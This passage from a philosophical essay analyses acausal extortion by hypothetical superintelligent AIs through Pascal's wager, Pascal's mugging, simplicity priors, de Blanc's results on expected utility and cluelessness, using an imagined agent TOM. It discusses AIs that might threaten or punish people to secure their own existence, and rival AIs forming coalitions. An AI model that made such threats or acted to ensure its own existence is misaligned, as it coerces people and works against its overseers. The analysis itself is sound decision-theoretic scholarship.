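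The bound rules out very large differences in weight between opposites, but at its limit one of the two would still have more than 99.9 per cent of their combined weight, and TOM could not treat them as evenly matched. Two unrelated goals could easily differ in description length by 300 bits, a factor of about 10^90, while a goal and its opposite differ by only the few bits needed to change a sign. This contradicts the person who had started the extortion discussion, who thought that an AI with a given goal, such as filling the universe with watery planets, was much more likely than one with exactly the opposite goal because the opposite would be much more complicated.

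TOM would still have to find out which of the two is simpler, and that depends on the programming language. *R* may be shorter in a language that describes what beings want in terms of rewards, and −*R* may be shorter in one that uses costs. The length of a description in two general-purpose languages can differ by at most the length of a program that translates between them but, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, there is no limit to how long that program might be. Someone could even design a language in which the single symbol 0 is the full description of a being of their choice.

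In another forum discussion, a defender of simplicity priors said that simple computers can usually imitate each other with a few hundred extra bits, and considered that a small number. A critic replied that even a hundred bits amounts to a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. A change of language could therefore reverse an enormous difference in weight between two unrelated beings. For a being and its opposite, the weights stay within the bound in any language that can reverse a sign briefly, but a change of language may still switch which weight is larger.

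Scientists can often tolerate this because priors based on different languages lead to increasingly similar conclusions as data accumulate. But TOM will never have any data about EGBERT, so its conclusions would always depend on the language it happened to choose.

Müller, in *Defining Algorithmic Probability or Complexity in a Machine-Independent Way is Impossible*, studied a natural way to remove this dependence on the choice of computer. It assumes that an unnatural computer should be hard for other computers to imitate. Computers are imagined imitating each other at random, and each is weighted by how often it turns up in the long run. Müller shows that no stable long-run frequencies exist for the set of all computers.

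Even after choosing a language, TOM could not calculate its prior exactly, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for every hypothesis. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, also object that "simplicity" is ambiguous. If an efficient language is one that gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, then calling a hypothesis simple just means calling it likely. TOM would have to know which beings were likely before it could choose the language.

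### Fame

The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had made no arrangements. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon. Schelling called such a choice a focal point, an option that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to find it obvious.

The person who started the extortion discussion thought the AI Roko imagined might be a focal point. Many more people have heard of it than of any rival, so a rival would have fewer people to influence. If this is right, TOM could choose the best-known threatener without comparing the lengths of programs.

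Another participant replied that fame among humans, who are largely clueless about these matters, has very little effect on which being will exist, since that depends on how AI development turns out. The first person agreed, but thought fame might still affect what a being chose to do once it existed. This would require the being to know what was famous on Earth. An AI built on Earth could know this through an ordinary causal connection, but EGBERT has no access to human culture.

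Grand Central Station works as a focal point because both people know the city. The second participant thought that nobody knew what a focal point among superintelligences would look like, or whether one existed. The two people also want to meet, whereas the target of a threat does not want to find the threatener.

A threatener can also become famous for reasons unrelated to whether it will exist. Roko's threatener became famous largely because the forum banned discussion of it. A commenter on *who's afraid of acausal trades* notes a similar accident in the usual account of Pascal's wager, where Pascal considers only atheism and the traditional god of his own culture. A different god would have seemed the obvious candidate to someone from another culture, but their upbringing would not have been evidence about which gods exist.

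### How a mind comes to exist

The way minds are likely to arise gives a better reason for unequal weights. In a LessWrong discussion, one person applied the many-gods objection to future AIs. Another replied that people build AIs to be useful rather than picking them at random from the space of possible minds, and that a random mind would almost certainly be unable to do anything useful. Most of the probability therefore lies in a tiny part of that space, where the many-gods objection does not automatically apply.

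Neural networks support the idea that the process matters more than the number of possibilities. Belrose and Pope describe networks that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. An astronomical number of functions give the right answers to those 992 problems and wrong answers to nearly all the others. Anyone who gave equal weight to every function that fit the training set would have been practically certain that the networks would fail on new problems, but they learned to solve them. Bad solutions were also possible to reach. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that did almost perfectly in training and no better than chance on new examples. These were often close neighbours of the good networks that ordinary training finds.

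*Counting arguments in AI safety* makes a similar argument about animals. Of the possible sets of DNA that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, very few might produce legs, yet evolution has produced legs repeatedly. A critic in the comments answered that counting still provides a starting point, to be revised in light of how training works. The author agreed that counts are some evidence, but thought they should carry less weight the further they are from how people actually train AI systems.

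It is less clear how much the process reveals about a being's demands. An AI has to be capable to be useful, so its purpose narrows down its abilities, but a capable AI could still want many different things. In the many-gods discussion, the objector raised the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that destroys the world to make more paperclips. The reply was that even this AI fits the argument, because paperclips have economic value and someone could have built it to make them. But if so, an AI can be useful to its builders and still have goals they would never have chosen.

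Sometimes a little knowledge is enough to predict what a much more capable mind will prefer. The person who had started the extortion discussion pointed out that anyone who knows the rules of chess can predict that Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, will usually give up a pawn rather than a queen, even though no human can predict its exact moves. This prediction works because people know the rules and know that programmers built Stockfish to win. Another participant replied that nobody understands acausal trade nearly as well, so people have no similar basis for predicting how a superintelligence would behave in one.

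Beings with nearly any goals might share some wishes. Most could do more for their goals if they existed and had resources, so the person who started the discussion expected future AIs to want to exist. But each AI would want its own existence, and the other participant pointed out that making one AI more likely makes another less likely. Knowing that they all want to exist therefore doesn't help anyone choose among them, just as knowing that every candidate wants votes doesn't help a voter.

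The first person replied that AIs with only slight differences might regard each other as nearly the same being, and that AIs without human values might form a coalition. The other participant saw no reason to expect such a coalition, because these AIs would probably differ from one another as much as from AIs with human values. This participant guessed that AIs with roughly human values might even be the largest single group, because partial successes at giving AIs such values would resemble one another, while the failures would have a huge range of goals. Neither participant offered evidence for estimating how probable these guesses were.

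TOM may learn more from the process about how many beings make no demand on it. Somebody who builds an AI to design medicines or run a factory has no reason to make it care about an empty plot of land. One participant asked why anyone would design an AI prone to acausal extortion. The person who had started the discussion feared that nobody would need to design it that way, because extortion might be useful for many different goals. That depends on whether threats work and whether carrying them out gains anything, and knowing what people build AIs for doesn't settle either question. But if most of the AIs that people would build are indifferent to TOM's plot, then *P*(*D* given *E*), the chance that a being makes a certain demand if it exists, is small for every demand about the plot.

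Facts about how people build AIs are ordinary evidence, and they apply only to AIs that people build. TOM knows nothing about EGBERT's makers, or whether it had any. TOM could suppose that EGBERT was also built to be useful, but what counts as useful would depend on what its makers wanted. TOM would then have to choose among countless possible makers, with no more evidence about them than it had about EGBERT and EGBERT-2.

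## Do opposite demands cancel out?

Instead of choosing one being to act on, TOM could weight all of them by its prior and see whether the demands on one side outweigh those on the other. Many people who dismiss acausal threats expect the demands to cancel, leaving TOM free to do as it likes, because for every being that would punish TOM for leaving the plot bare, another would punish it for planting a garden.

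In the LessWrong discussion of acausal extortion, one participant compared the possible threateners to the gods in Pascal's wager. The participant argued that there are so many of them, responding to so many different things, that each can have only a small influence on what a person should do. Anyone who took them all into account would, the participant expected, behave normally. Philosophers have debated the religious version of this argument since the eighteenth century, and the argument is harder to make precise than it looks.

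### Pascal's wager and the rival gods

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal (1623–1662) thought that reason could not settle whether God exists, but that people should try to believe anyway because of what they stood to gain. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* sets out, a believer gains infinite happiness if God exists. Every other outcome has some finite value. If *p* is the probability that God exists and *f* is the value of believing when there is no God, the expected value of believing is

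*p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × *f* = ∞.

The expected value of not believing is finite. Infinity multiplied by any positive number is still infinity, so it makes no difference whether *p* is a half or one in a billion.

Denis Diderot replied to Pascal's wager in 1746 that "An Imam could reason just as well this way." This is the many-gods objection, and later writers added many more rivals. In 1966 James Cargile pointed out that for every real number *x* there might be a god who prefers contemplating *x* to any other activity. The rivals don't have to be gods, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* suggests machines that produce infinite pleasure. Mougin and Sober (1994), in *Betting against Pascal's Wager*, consider only one traditional objection successful, which is that Pascal didn't justify his choice of one theology. They also imagine undiscovered laws of nature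 that give atheists eternal pleasure after death and theists eternal pain.

Adding rival gods does not by itself make their demands cancel. If one god saves only Christians, another saves only Muslims, and none saves unbelievers, then either faith has infinite expected value and unbelief does not. Diderot's objection that an imam could make the same argument shows that the wager cannot choose between religions, but the case against unbelief would cancel only if some possible being wanted people not to believe.

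Martin (1983), in *Pascal’s Wager as an Argument for Not Believing in God*, imagines a being he calls the Perverse Master, which punishes forever anyone who believes in a supernatural being, including itself, and rewards anyone who believes in none. Martin argues that for any god with infinite rewards, one can conceive of another whose rewards and punishments offset them. Once the infinite values cancel, only finite ones remain, such as the time and money spent on worship, and he thinks these favour unbelief.

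Opposite infinite stakes do not cancel to zero, because infinity minus infinity is undefined. If it were zero, subtracting ∞ from both sides of ∞ + 1 = ∞ would give 1 = 0. Infinite stakes also make Pascal's advice no better than any other by expected value. Anthony Duff and Alan Hájek noticed that someone who tosses a coin and believes in God only if it lands heads has an expected value of ½ × ∞, which is still ∞. Going out for a hamburger also has infinite expected value, provided there is some small chance that the person will end up a believer anyway.

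Martin admits in a footnote that the argument does not work exactly the same way when rewards and punishments are finite. He thinks a slight modification would fix this, but does not have space to show how. The finite case matters most for TOM, since even EGBERT made only a trillion copies.

### Favouring the likelier god

Two opposite rewards of the same size need not balance, even if both are infinite. Jackson and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, describe two heavens that offer the same happiness forever. A person has a 0.000001 chance of getting into the first if they choose it, and a 0.999999 chance of getting into the second if they choose that. The standard calculation gives both choices infinite value, but anybody would choose the second.

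Jackson and Rogers therefore compare how the totals grow. They multiply the yearly happiness or suffering each choice would bring under each worldview by that worldview's probability, add up the results for each choice, and find the ratio the totals approach as the period lengthens. Their example is a fictional man, Peter, who gives atheism a probability of 0.5, Islam 0.03, and Christianity 0.01, and divides the rest among five other worldviews. Atheism is Peter's best choice over a century but his worst over ten thousand years, because by then the rewards and punishments of the afterlife have begun to dominate. In the long run, Islam comes first, ahead of Christianity by a ratio of 5 to 3.

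Peter expects Islam and Christianity to offer the same rewards and punishments, so if their probabilities were swapped, Christianity would lead by the same ratio as Islam does now. He can therefore use the method to choose between them only because he started with definite opinions about which was more likely.

Jackson and Rogers also consider the objection that there are infinitely many possible gods. They reply that any decision involves infinitely many ways the world could be, and people always leave most of them out. This is a fair defence of everyday decisions, where far-fetched possibilities rarely change the answer, but it helps less when the stakes are so large that one could. Peter can at least start with religions that people practise, whereas TOM would have to decide which beings to leave out when all of them are far-fetched.

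Bartha (2018), in *Pascal’s Wager and the Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*, defends the wager differently, by asking what happens to someone who keeps taking it. Pascal advised people to act in ways that encourage belief. Someone who does so should become more confident, and will then face the wager again with different probabilities. Bartha treats the gods like populations competing to survive, so a god who looks like a good bet in one round becomes more probable in the next. Only probabilities that this process would leave unchanged are worth acting on.

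A simpler process than Bartha's shows why this might favour one god. Suppose each of two gods saves only its own followers, and someone gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The first looks one and a half times as good a bet. If the person reweights each probability in proportion to how good the bet looks, the two become 0.69 and 0.31 after one round and 0.84 and 0.16 after two, and eventually the first god has almost all the probability. If the person had started with 0.4 and 0.6, the second god would have ended up with almost all of it.

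In this simple case, stability only magnifies an initial preference. Stability is also a property of the person deliberating. TOM might settle into a stable belief in EGBERT because obeying EGBERT had seemed worthwhile, but that would not make EGBERT any more likely to exist.

Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager*, agrees that the likelier god should win but avoids infinity altogether. He represents salvation by *H*, a finite number as large as one likes, and compares a god who saves Christians with a god who saves only people who do not believe in any god. If their probabilities are *p* and *q*, believing is the better choice only if

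*p* − *q* > *f* / *H*,

where *f* is what belief costs in this life. With *H* so large, *f*/*H* is practically zero, and all that matters is which god is likelier.

Duncan thinks scripture gives the Christian god a very slight advantage. But a good god who left people without sufficient evidence would more plausibly reward those who withheld belief than those who believed anyway. Duncan puts the probability of each god far below one per cent and doubts that anyone can estimate them finely enough to say which is higher. His conclusion is more cautious than Martin's, because he doesn't claim that the two gods balance.

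### Pascal's mugging

Very large finite stakes cause a separate problem, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, describes it as a tiny probability of an extremely large payoff dominating an expected-value calculation. Yudkowsky invented the name, and Nick Bostrom published the best-known version in 2009. In Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with far more than it contains. When Pascal doesn't believe him, the mugger asks what probability he gives to the promise being kept, then raises the offer until its expected value exceeds the contents of the wallet.

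One natural reply is that an opposite mugger is just as likely. Perhaps somebody with the same powers will reward Pascal tomorrow only if he keeps his wallet. If Pascal gives both possibilities the same probability, they cancel out however large the reward is, and he only has to decide whether he wants to keep his wallet.

The mugger's request for the wallet is evidence. Suppose one in ten of the beings who would reward Pascal for paying would ask him to pay, but only one in a hundred of those who would reward him for refusing would do so. If Pascal had thought the two kinds equally likely before the request, he should now think the first kind ten times as likely as the second. Both may still be very improbable, since nearly everyone who makes such offers is lying. But if the reward is large enough, a tenfold difference between two very small probabilities is enough to decide whether he should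 pay.

The reply is therefore stronger against EGBERT than against the mugger. EGBERT has never asked TOM for anything, so TOM has received no request that could make one kind of being more likely than the other. But TOM's prior might have favored one kind from the start.

### Adding up the demands

TOM can put the question as a sum. Let *A* be some act, and let *c* be what it costs. Each model that TOM can build has a probability *p* of being real and responding as the model predicts. It also has a stake *s*, which is the difference that *A* would make to how TOM fares. The stake is positive if *A* would earn a reward or avoid a penalty, negative if *A* would bring a penalty or lose a reward, and zero if the being doesn't care. The net value of *A* is

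*p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + *p*₃*s*₃ + … − *c*.

Where the probabilities come from is the unsolved problem of the previous section, so suppose for now that TOM simply has them. Let *A* be planting a garden on the empty plot, at a cost of 10 units of whatever TOM values. One possible being, the demander, wants the garden and has a probability of 10^−6. An opponent wants the plot left bare and is 0.9 times as likely. Both have a stake of 10^9, and no other being cares. The net value of planting is

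10^−6 × 10^9 − 0.9 × 10^−6 × 10^9 − 10 = 1,000 − 900 − 10 = 90.

TOM should plant the garden, although almost certainly neither being exists. The opposite demand cancels nine tenths of the demander's influence, but the remaining tenth is still ten times what TOM loses by planting. Planting would stop being worthwhile only if the two probabilities were within one per cent of each other.

If TOM has the two probabilities reversed, the sum becomes 900 − 1,000 − 10 = −110, and TOM should leave the plot alone. The table shows how the answer changes with the opponent's probability, and what happens if both stakes are a thousand times larger.

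| Opponent's probability divided by the demander's | Net value with stakes of 10^9 | Net value with stakes of 10^12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 999,990 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 99,990 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 9,990 |
| 1 | −10 | −10 |
| 1.1 | −110 | −100,010 |

The answer is the same in both columns only when the probabilities are exactly equal. As in Duncan's formula, the gap between them has to be smaller than the cost divided by the stake, so the limit shrinks as the stakes grow. Most people who say that opposite demands cancel mean only that the probabilities are roughly equal, which is not enough when the stakes are high.

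Equal probabilities are not enough to make the demands cancel either, because the stakes also have to match. If the two beings were equally likely but the opponent's stake were two per cent smaller, planting would be worth 1,000 − 980 − 10 = 10. An opponent half as likely as the demander but with twice the stake would balance it.

A worried participant in the extortion discussion said that even a one per cent chance of a terrible outcome was no reason for complacency. But that figure alone does not show that complying would help, because complying might lead to something equally bad. Only the difference between the two probabilities counts, so a lower probability is not always more reassuring. Suppose either terrible outcome would be 10^9 units bad and complying would itself be 10 units bad. The probabilities then have to be within 10^−8 of each other for the difference in risk to matter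 less than the harm of complying. If each is about one in a million, they have to agree to within one per cent. If each is about one in a thousand, they have to agree to within a thousandth of one per cent.

Under a simplicity prior, two beings are either equally likely or differ in likelihood by a factor of at least two, because every description is a whole number of bits long. If the opponent takes one more bit to describe than the demander, planting is worth 1,000 − 500 − 10 = 490. If TOM then switches to a programming language in which the demander takes one more bit than the opponent, planting is worth 500 − 1,000 − 10 = −510. The bound on how far the weights of opposite goals can differ is much too loose to rule out this reversal.

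The demands could still cancel out if TOM doesn't know which being is likelier. Suppose it gives equal weight to the demander being likelier, which makes planting worth 90, and to the opponent being likelier by the same amount, which makes planting worth −110. The average is −10, which is just the cost of the garden. So the demands can cancel even when the beings aren't equally likely, as long as TOM is evenly split on which is likelier.

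This is the best version of the cancellation claim, and it holds even if the weights are slightly unequal. Planting becomes worthwhile only once TOM is more than 55 per cent confident that the demander is ahead, though with stakes of 10^12 that threshold falls to 50.005 per cent. The equal weights also come from applying the principle of indifference to TOM's opinions about the beings. An agent that distrusts the principle when it is applied to the beings themselves has no obvious reason to trust it here.

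### Would a future AI's wish to exist tip the balance?

The worried participant thought that future AIs were not comparable to Pascal's gods and muggers. A god who punishes belief may be as plausible as one who rewards it. But many people expect somebody to build a superintelligence, which would probably want to exist whatever its goals. An AI that wanted people to prevent its existence would be very strange, so an AI that wanted their help should be much more likely than its exact opposite. If the opponent were only a thousandth as likely as the demander, the example would give 1,000 − 1 − 10 = 989.

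This argument is better than the appeals to fame or simplicity because it relies on something that beings with very different goals would have in common. It does not apply to EGBERT, which already exists and doesn't need TOM's help. It concerns AIs that people might build, but it assumes the wrong kind of opponent. An AI doesn't need a strange goal to object to someone's helping a rival, since it may simply want to exist itself. Because rival AIs compete for the same future, the same wish to exist would lead one to welcome an act and another to object to it.

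Suppose three AIs, X, Y and Z, might each come to exist, and exactly one of them will. Some act raises X's chances a little and lowers the chances of Y and Z by half as much each. Each AI would respond in proportion to what it gained or lost, and each has the same small probability of existing and responding in this way. With X's stake at 10^9 and the other two at half that, the sum is

1,000 − 500 − 500 − 10 = −10.

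The demands cancel even though all three AIs want to exist and none wants the opposite. The same would happen with a hundred rivals, because their losses would still add up to X's gain. But if X were ten per cent more likely than each of the others to exist and respond, the sum would be 1,100 − 1,000 − 10 = 90. Rivalry removes the apparent advantage of wanting to exist, but the AI that an act favours may still be more likely to respond than the ones it harms.

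The worried participant answered that there might be no competition if only one AI ever gained control. Another participant replied that the argument requires only that more than one outcome be *possible*. The rivals are the AIs that might have come to exist, and if only one can gain control, each has more to lose.

The worried participant had suggested that slightly different AIs regard each other as nearly the same being. If so, small influences would not create rivals, but the other participant replied that an AI would then have no reason to threaten someone who could alter it only slightly. The worried participant thought an AI might care even about tiny changes in its chances, but then the AIs that lost by those changes would care too.

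A more serious difficulty is that an act might make it more likely that *some* AI exists without favouring any particular one. X, Y and Z could then all gain, and the only negative term in the sum would be the burden of acting. Someone who raised this possibility in a separate LessWrong discussion also suggested an answer, which is that a small difference now could lead to a very different AI later, so an AI might still object to help that was not meant for it in particular. This is plausible, since even a change in timing could affect who builds the first such system and how. But it is a guess about a complicated process, and it doesn't show that the gains and losses would be equal.

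An AI that wants to exist won't necessarily be disposed to punish. The sum includes only the probabilities of beings that exist, make the demand *and* follow through, and most AIs that want to exist might never threaten anyone. Some might care about people and object to threats made on their behalf. The argument from wanting to exist therefore establishes much less than it seems to, though these objections do not show that the sum is zero.

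### When the sum has no value

So far TOM has added up a few beings at a time. A full list would be endless, and whoever adds the last being to a short list can decide the result. Martin anticipated this problem. A believer might answer the Perverse Master with another god whose rewards tip the balance back toward belief, but the unbeliever can then add another, and so on forever. Martin concluded that all the values would cancel in the long run.

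Pairing each god with its opposite does not show that their demands cancel out, because it is only one way of adding them up, and other ways give different totals. In the endless sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, for example, if TOM pairs each 1 with the −1 after it, every pair comes to zero. If it sets the first 1 aside and pairs each −1 with the 1 after it, the total seems to be 1. If it takes two positive terms for every negative one, the running total grows without limit, even though it still uses every term exactly once.

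An endless sum has a definite total only if its terms shrink towards zero. TOM gives a more complicated being a lower weight, but this doesn't guarantee that the terms shrink, because a slightly longer description can specify a much larger stake. The text "10^10" stands for ten billion. Adding three characters gives "10^10^10", a one followed by ten billion zeros. If three characters amount to 24 bits, the weight falls by a factor of about 17 million, while the stake grows by a factor with nearly ten billion digits.

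The mathematician Peter de Blanc proved that this is a general problem. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that has seen only part of how its environment behaves. Its hypotheses include every computable rule that fits what it has seen. De Blanc makes two main assumptions:

- Every such hypothesis has a positive probability, and some algorithm can calculate a minimum for it. A simplicity prior satisfies this, because anyone who has a program can count its bits.
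- The agent's utility function, which says how much it values each outcome, is computable and unbounded. However large a number one names, some outcome is at least that good or at least that bad.

The proof uses a function *B* that grows too fast for any computable function to stay above it forever. With all programs listed in order, *B*(*n*) is the largest number that any of the first *n* programs prints before stopping. If some computable function *f* did stay above *B* forever, somebody could write a program that worked out its own place *n* in the list and printed a number larger than *f*(*n*).

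The minimum probabilities are computable, so they can shrink only at a computable rate. De Blanc constructs a series of hypotheses whose utilities grow as fast as *B*. Infinitely many of these hypotheses have a utility at least as large as 1 divided by their probability. Multiplying the two gives a term of size 1 or more each time, so the sum does not converge.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that interacts with its environment repeatedly and chooses a policy for the whole future. If the agent's utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of any policy is either undefined or +∞. If it has no lower limit, the expected utility is either undefined or −∞. If it has neither limit, both statements hold, so the expected utility is undefined. This version assumes that the agent values only its own perceptions, which de Blanc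 calls perhaps the most questionable assumption in the paper. He compares such an agent to a person who cares about perceiving family and friends but not about the people themselves.

An undefined sum is different from a sum of zero. If the demands of all the possible beings added up to zero, only the cost of the garden would remain, and TOM would have a reason not to plant it. If the demands have no total, subtracting the garden's cost of 10 still leaves no total. The theory then gives TOM no reason either to obey a threat or to refuse it. It doesn't even give TOM a reason to avoid pointless expense, because the same failure affects every choice TOM could make.

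The problem remains if we compare the two choices being by being instead of working out a total for each. TOM can also describe beings for which the *difference* between planting and not planting grows as fast as de Blanc's utilities, and then the differences have no total either.

De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the problem. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses, or value something other than its perceptions, though whether that works depends on what it values. It could also have a utility function that no algorithm can compute. For example, if the utility of an experience were the length of the shortest program that describes it, utility would be unbounded, but every policy would have a finite expected utility. The simplest remedy is a bounded utility function, in which the utility of every outcome lies between −*M* and *M* for some number *M*. The probabilities add up to at most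 1, so the expected utility must also lie between −*M* and *M*, and it is the same in whatever order the agent adds the terms.

A bound on utility also stops Pascal's mugger from making up for a falling probability by raising his offer. A forum writer troubled by Roko's argument argued that some suffering would always be bad enough to outweigh everything else. A reader objected that the suffering also had to be likely enough, which is correct if utility is bounded. If the most that any being could have at stake is *S*, a being with probability *p* can never justify a loss greater than *p* × *S*. The agent can reach this result without ignoring small probabilities.

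Whether a bound protects TOM therefore depends on how low it is. If no stake could exceed 10^6, the demander would contribute only 10^−6 × 10^6 = 1 to the sum. This is less than the 10 lost by planting, so planting would not be worthwhile even without an opponent. But a low bound has the uncomfortable consequence that once an outcome is close to the worst possible value, doubling the number of people it harms makes it hardly any worse. A bound that allows stakes of 10^9 changes nothing in the original example, where planting is still worth 90, or −110 if TOM has the two probabilities the wrong way round.

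## What should an agent do if it cannot tell which way the sum comes out?

TOM's sum had a clear result only because the example gave exact probabilities for the demander, which wants a garden on the empty plot, and the opponent, which wants the plot left bare. Without those probabilities, TOM might still argue that its ignorance is balanced, so the demands cancel on average. Whether that is reasonable depends on the kind of ignorance. Philosophers have studied this question through the more ordinary problem that nobody can foresee most effects of their actions.

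### Simple and complex cluelessness

Suppose someone stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. Both then reach later points on their journeys at slightly different times, and so delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which child it is. Everything that child and its descendants do will depend partly on the decision to help. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2016) concludes that these unforeseen effects almost certainly matter more than the help itself.

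The effects are also very unlikely to actually cancel out. If ten thousand independent effects each make the world one unit better or worse at random, the total will on average be about 80 units away from zero. That distance grows with the square root of the number of effects.

The effects do cancel in expectation. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but for every story in which it does, there is an exactly matching one in which *not* helping does. Greaves thinks it is clear that the two should get equal probabilities, and if so, they add nothing to the expected value of helping. This argument relies on some form of the principle of indifference, which leads to contradictions if people apply it without restriction. Greaves argues that a restricted form must nevertheless be right, because medical trials, for example, rely on priors that favour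 no particular result.

Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless. Complex cluelessness arises when someone has reasons to expect better long-term effects from one act, different reasons to expect better effects from the other, and no clear way to weigh them. For example, giving out bednets against malaria saves children's lives, which probably changes the size of the population. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, and no plausible principle gives a claim a probability of one half just because the arguments about it are inconclusive.

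TOM's ignorance of EGBERT looks simple, because for every possible EGBERT that wants a garden there is another that wants the plot bare, and TOM has observed nothing that favours either.

But swapping "garden" for "bare plot" may not produce an exact match. A garden contains living things, needs water and takes work to maintain, and a being might care about any of these for reasons that have no counterpart among the reasons for wanting bare soil. TOM also has no common scale for weighing the different kinds of considerations it has come across, such as how long a being's description is, what its makers would find useful, and whether it or its rivals would want to exist.

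The matching stories are most convincing for a being like EGBERT, about which TOM has nothing specific to say. For AIs that people might build, there are specific reasons on both sides, so the case looks more like the bednets. Symmetry is therefore least reassuring about the beings readers usually worry about. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes.

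### Probabilities that are not single numbers

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger who pulls three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, such as 54 per cent, seems unjustified. Many philosophers think a reasonable person would instead have an imprecise probability, such as a range from 10 to 80 per cent. More exactly, they represent the person's opinion by a set of probability functions, each compatible with the evidence.

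The case for ranges is that the evidence is too unspecific to support an exact probability. Even a person with unlimited computing power would have no better grounds for saying 54 per cent. In a passage that Elga quotes, the philosopher James Joyce calls imprecise probabilities "the proper response to unspecific evidence". Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, add that exact figures seem especially arbitrary to someone who knows there are relevant possibilities they have not thought of.

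Suppose TOM thinks that the demander and the opponent could each have any probability from 0.5 to 2 in a million. As before, each has a stake of 10^9 and the garden costs 10. The net value of planting is lowest if the demander is as unlikely as possible and the opponent as likely as possible:

500 − 2,000 − 10 = −1,510.

It is highest in the reverse case:

2,000 − 500 − 10 = 1,490.

If the two probabilities vary independently, the sum can therefore be anywhere between a large loss and a large gain. But if TOM knew that the opponent was exactly nine tenths as likely as the demander, the net value would lie between 40 and 190, and TOM should plant. TOM could be very unsure how likely each being was and still know what to do, as long as it knew how the two probabilities compared.

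### Choosing with a range

The most widely discussed rule for such cases is maximality. It permits an act unless some other act has a higher expected value according to *every* probability function in the set. Planting is better than leaving the plot bare according to some functions and worse according to others, so TOM may do either.

A small bonus for one act would break an exact tie, but it might not settle this case. If someone offered TOM 100 units to plant the garden, the net value would run from −1,410 to 1,590, and maximality would still permit both acts. Mogensen (2019) argues in *Maximal cluelessness* that maximality is hard to reconcile with many proposed priorities for doing the most good, because the indirect effects of acting on them are so important and so hard to assess.

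Greaves also considers a stricter rule, which permits an act only if no function favours a different act. Neither of TOM's acts would then be permissible, since for each act, some function favours the other. On a third view, it is indeterminate whether either act is permissible. Greaves finds this view the most promising account of why cluelessness feels uncomfortable, but it does not help TOM choose.

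A more cautious agent might choose the act whose lowest expected value is highest. Suppose both beings punish and neither rewards. Leaving the plot bare then has an expected loss of 500 to 2,000 units, and planting has one of 510 to 2,010, so the cautious agent leaves it bare. But the worst cases differ only by the 10 units lost in planting the garden. If the demander's highest probability were 2.1 in a million instead of 2, the expected loss from leaving the plot bare could reach 2,100, and the same rule would favour planting. TOM has no grounds for distinguishing between those two probabilities.

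The agent could also use the middle of each range. Both midpoints are 1.25 in a million, so planting is worth −10. But if the opponent's range ended at 1.9 instead of 2, its midpoint would be 1.2 and planting would be worth 1,250 − 1,200 − 10 = 40. Elga makes the same objection to midpoints in the toothpaste case. A range from 10 to 80 per cent has a midpoint of 45 per cent, so a ticket that pays $100 if the next object is toothpaste would be worth exactly $45. Evidence too vague to support a probability of exactly 45 per cent is also too vague to support that price.

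Elga's main argument is that ranges of probabilities cause trouble however people use them. Suppose someone is offered two bets on a claim *H*, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if *H* is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if *H* is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. Yet for someone whose probability for *H* runs from 10 to 80 per cent, the expected value of bet A runs from −$5 to $12.50, and that of bet B from −$7.50 to $10. Maximality lets this person turn down both bets and so miss a certain gain. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational agent always has exact probabilities, though two such agents might have different ones.

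TOM could waste resources in a similar way. It might use 10 units to plant a garden on Monday and another 10 to dig it up on Tuesday, since maximality permits each step. It would end up with a bare plot, as if it had done nothing, and 20 fewer units.

One answer is to judge whole plans. Kollin and colleagues favour an approach by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz that rules out a plan if another workable plan is better according to every probability function. Planting and then digging up is worse than doing nothing, so TOM should not do both. This prevents the waste without requiring exact probabilities, though it means what TOM may do on Tuesday depends partly on what it did on Monday. It doesn't settle whether TOM should plant in the first place.

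Elliott Thornley won the Effective Altruism Forum's August 2026 essay competition on cluelessness (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). He pointed out that maximality can permit an act that no function ranks best. For example, TOM might plant half the plot at a cost of 8, with each being imposing half its penalty. Some functions rank this above planting the whole plot and others rank it above planting nothing, so maximality permits it. But tossing a coin to decide between planting the whole plot and planting nothing has an average cost of 5, which makes it 3 units better than planting half according to every function. Thornley's argument therefore rules out planting half the plot, but it doesn't rule out planting all of it or none.

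Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected that a single function that ranks the acts differently can turn a clear preference into no preference at all, and proposed degrees of preference instead. One formula divides the difference between the midpoints of two acts' ranges by half the ranges' combined width, so a result of 1 means the ranges only just touch. For TOM, this gives a preference of 10/1,500, or less than 0.01, for leaving the plot bare. One judge replied that the ends of such ranges are too fuzzy to support even a comparison of degrees. The judges, who included Mogensen and two of the inventors of bracketing, found promise in the winning essays but, according to Aldred and Tremlett, did not significantly change their minds.

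### Setting aside what one is clueless about

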